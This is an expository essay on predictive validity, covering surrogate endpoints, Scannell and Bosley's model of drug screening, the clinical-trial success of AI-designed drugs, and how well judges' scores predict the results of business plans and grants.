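A surrogate can fail even when it is clearly linked to the outcome. People with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Both drugs had suppressed irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

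Animal results are often unreliable too. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomised trials in people. For stroke, researchers have found no evidence that animal results carry over.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, call the missing quality *predictive validity*. A test has high predictive validity if it ranks drug candidates in nearly the same order as a later and more definitive measure would, such as success in patients. They express it as the correlation $\rho$ between the test result $Y$ and the later result $R$. In their model both follow a normal distribution. The company develops only molecules whose test result reaches a threshold $y_t$, and a molecule is a success if its later result reaches $r_t$. The share of chosen molecules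 that succeed is

$$\frac{P(Y \geq y_t \text{ and } R \geq r_t)}{P(Y \geq y_t)}.$$

A company can raise this share by screening more molecules, which lets it keep only those with exceptional test results, or by finding a test with a higher $\rho$. The table compares the two strategies using figures calculated from the model, assuming that one molecule in 100 would succeed in patients.

| Molecules screened for each one chosen | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
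|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 21% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 3.0% | 28% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3% | 35% | 57% |

Suppose the company starts with 10,000 molecules and a correlation of 0.4, so that 21 percent of its choices succeed. Screening ten times as many molecules raises the success rate to 28 percent. Improving the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 35 percent, about as much as screening 100 times as many. With a correlation of 0.1, even a hundredfold increase in screening barely changes the success rate. More screening becomes relatively more valuable only when the test is already very good and successes are extremely rare.

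Scannell and Bosley argue that few people in the drug industry would notice a change of 0.1 in a correlation, whereas everyone notices a tenfold increase in speed. They offer this as one reason drug research became less efficient while its tools improved. Chemists in the 1980s and 1990s learned to make about 800 times as many molecules per year, yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010.

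They also suggest, more speculatively, that good tests tend to fall out of use because they work. If an animal model predicts human results well, companies soon use it to find effective treatments, and interest moves to diseases whose models predict badly. The average quality of the tests in use could then decline even if no individual test got worse.

Combining several weak tests doesn't easily make up for the lack of a good one. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of molecules would succeed and each test passes the highest-scoring tenth. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with patients' results, the company screens 14 molecules for every success it finds. With three tests that each have a correlation of 0.6 with patients' results and with one another, it screens 70 per success, and a smaller share of its final choices succeed.

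Adding a second test can make the choice worse if it agrees closely with the first but is only weakly related to results in patients. Agreement among tests is therefore weak evidence that any of them works. The same applies to agreement among professional judges.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) examined molecules from companies that specialise in AI. Between 80 and 90 percent had succeeded in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety and dosage in a small group of people, well above the usual industry rate. In Phase II, which begins to test whether a drug works against the disease, about 40 percent had succeeded, close to the usual rate.

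We would expect roughly this result if AI had become good at designing molecules with properties that laboratories can measure, without improving predictions of what cures patients. But the Phase II figure is based on only a handful of drugs, and the count predates the AI systems of the past two years.

### Selection, prizes and luck

Field studies can make a good judge look bad, or a bad one look good, for several reasons. One is that researchers often see results only for the work the judge liked. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with success among all applicants. Among the quarter with the highest scores, the correlation falls to about 0.2 because their scores vary less.

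In Nigeria, the organisers had used a different score to remove three quarters of the applicants before the judges saw any business plans. Because the score was different, the loss was probably smaller than in this calculation, and the judges still gave the remaining plans very different marks. The study also had about 1,000 firms in each group, enough to detect a correlation as low as 0.1 in most cases. Selection could have made the judges look worse than they were, but they can't have been good at ranking the plans they saw.

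The problem is more serious for research grants because agencies rarely fund proposals that reviewers disliked. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* concludes that nobody had yet run a proper test of reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health. A proper test would require funding projects at random from the whole range of scores and carrying them out without the improvements that reviewers had suggested. Otherwise, a reviewer whose suggestions made a weak proposal succeed would appear to have misjudged it.

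Prizes can cause the opposite error, making judges look more accurate than they were, because winning itself improves a firm's results. In Nigeria, 94 percent of the winners were in business three years later, against 58 percent of the other entrants. But the organisers had chosen 720 of the winners by lottery from the semi-finalists, and those winners also did better than the semi-finalists who lost, so the money made much of the difference. In Ghana, firms with higher ratings had a better chance of winning a training course, but the course didn't help them grow, so it can't explain why the ratings predicted growth.

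Luck limits how well anyone can predict firms' results. If the quality of a plan accounted for 20 percent of the variation in firms' profits, even perfectly accurate scores of that quality would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45, with profits. Nobody knows the true percentage. In Nigeria, even the economists' statistical models, which used facts about the owners, explained less than 15 percent of the variation in any result.

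How good a plan looks also depends on when its results are measured. McKenzie and Sansone used results after three years, partly because the next survey took place during Nigeria's worst economic performance in 30 years. The same plan might have looked sound at one date and reckless at the other.

Another weakness of the competitions as tests of plans is that they did not record how closely owners followed their plans. A firm's accounts may reflect the decisions of an owner who abandoned the plan after a month. Si and colleagues avoided most of this problem by forbidding major changes and asking reviewers how faithful each project was to the original idea.

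A weak correlation shows that a judge's scores predicted results poorly in the conditions of the study, but it doesn't show that quality consists in results. Someone who thinks a good plan is one that was likely to succeed can say that the Nigerian judges estimated the chances badly. If a good plan is instead one with sound reasoning and consistent figures, the judges may have recognised such plans correctly, and these virtues may matter less to a new firm's success than its owner and luck do. The data fit both views. Concluding that a plan was bad only because the firm failed would repeat the mistake of Baron and Hershey's students, who gave sensible decisions lower ratings when they turned out badly by chance.

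A strong correlation between early judgments and later results wouldn't settle how to define quality either. In Nigeria, the owner's score on abstract puzzles predicted business survival better than the marks for the business plan did. An investor might sensibly give the puzzle score more weight, but that wouldn't make it part of the plan's quality.
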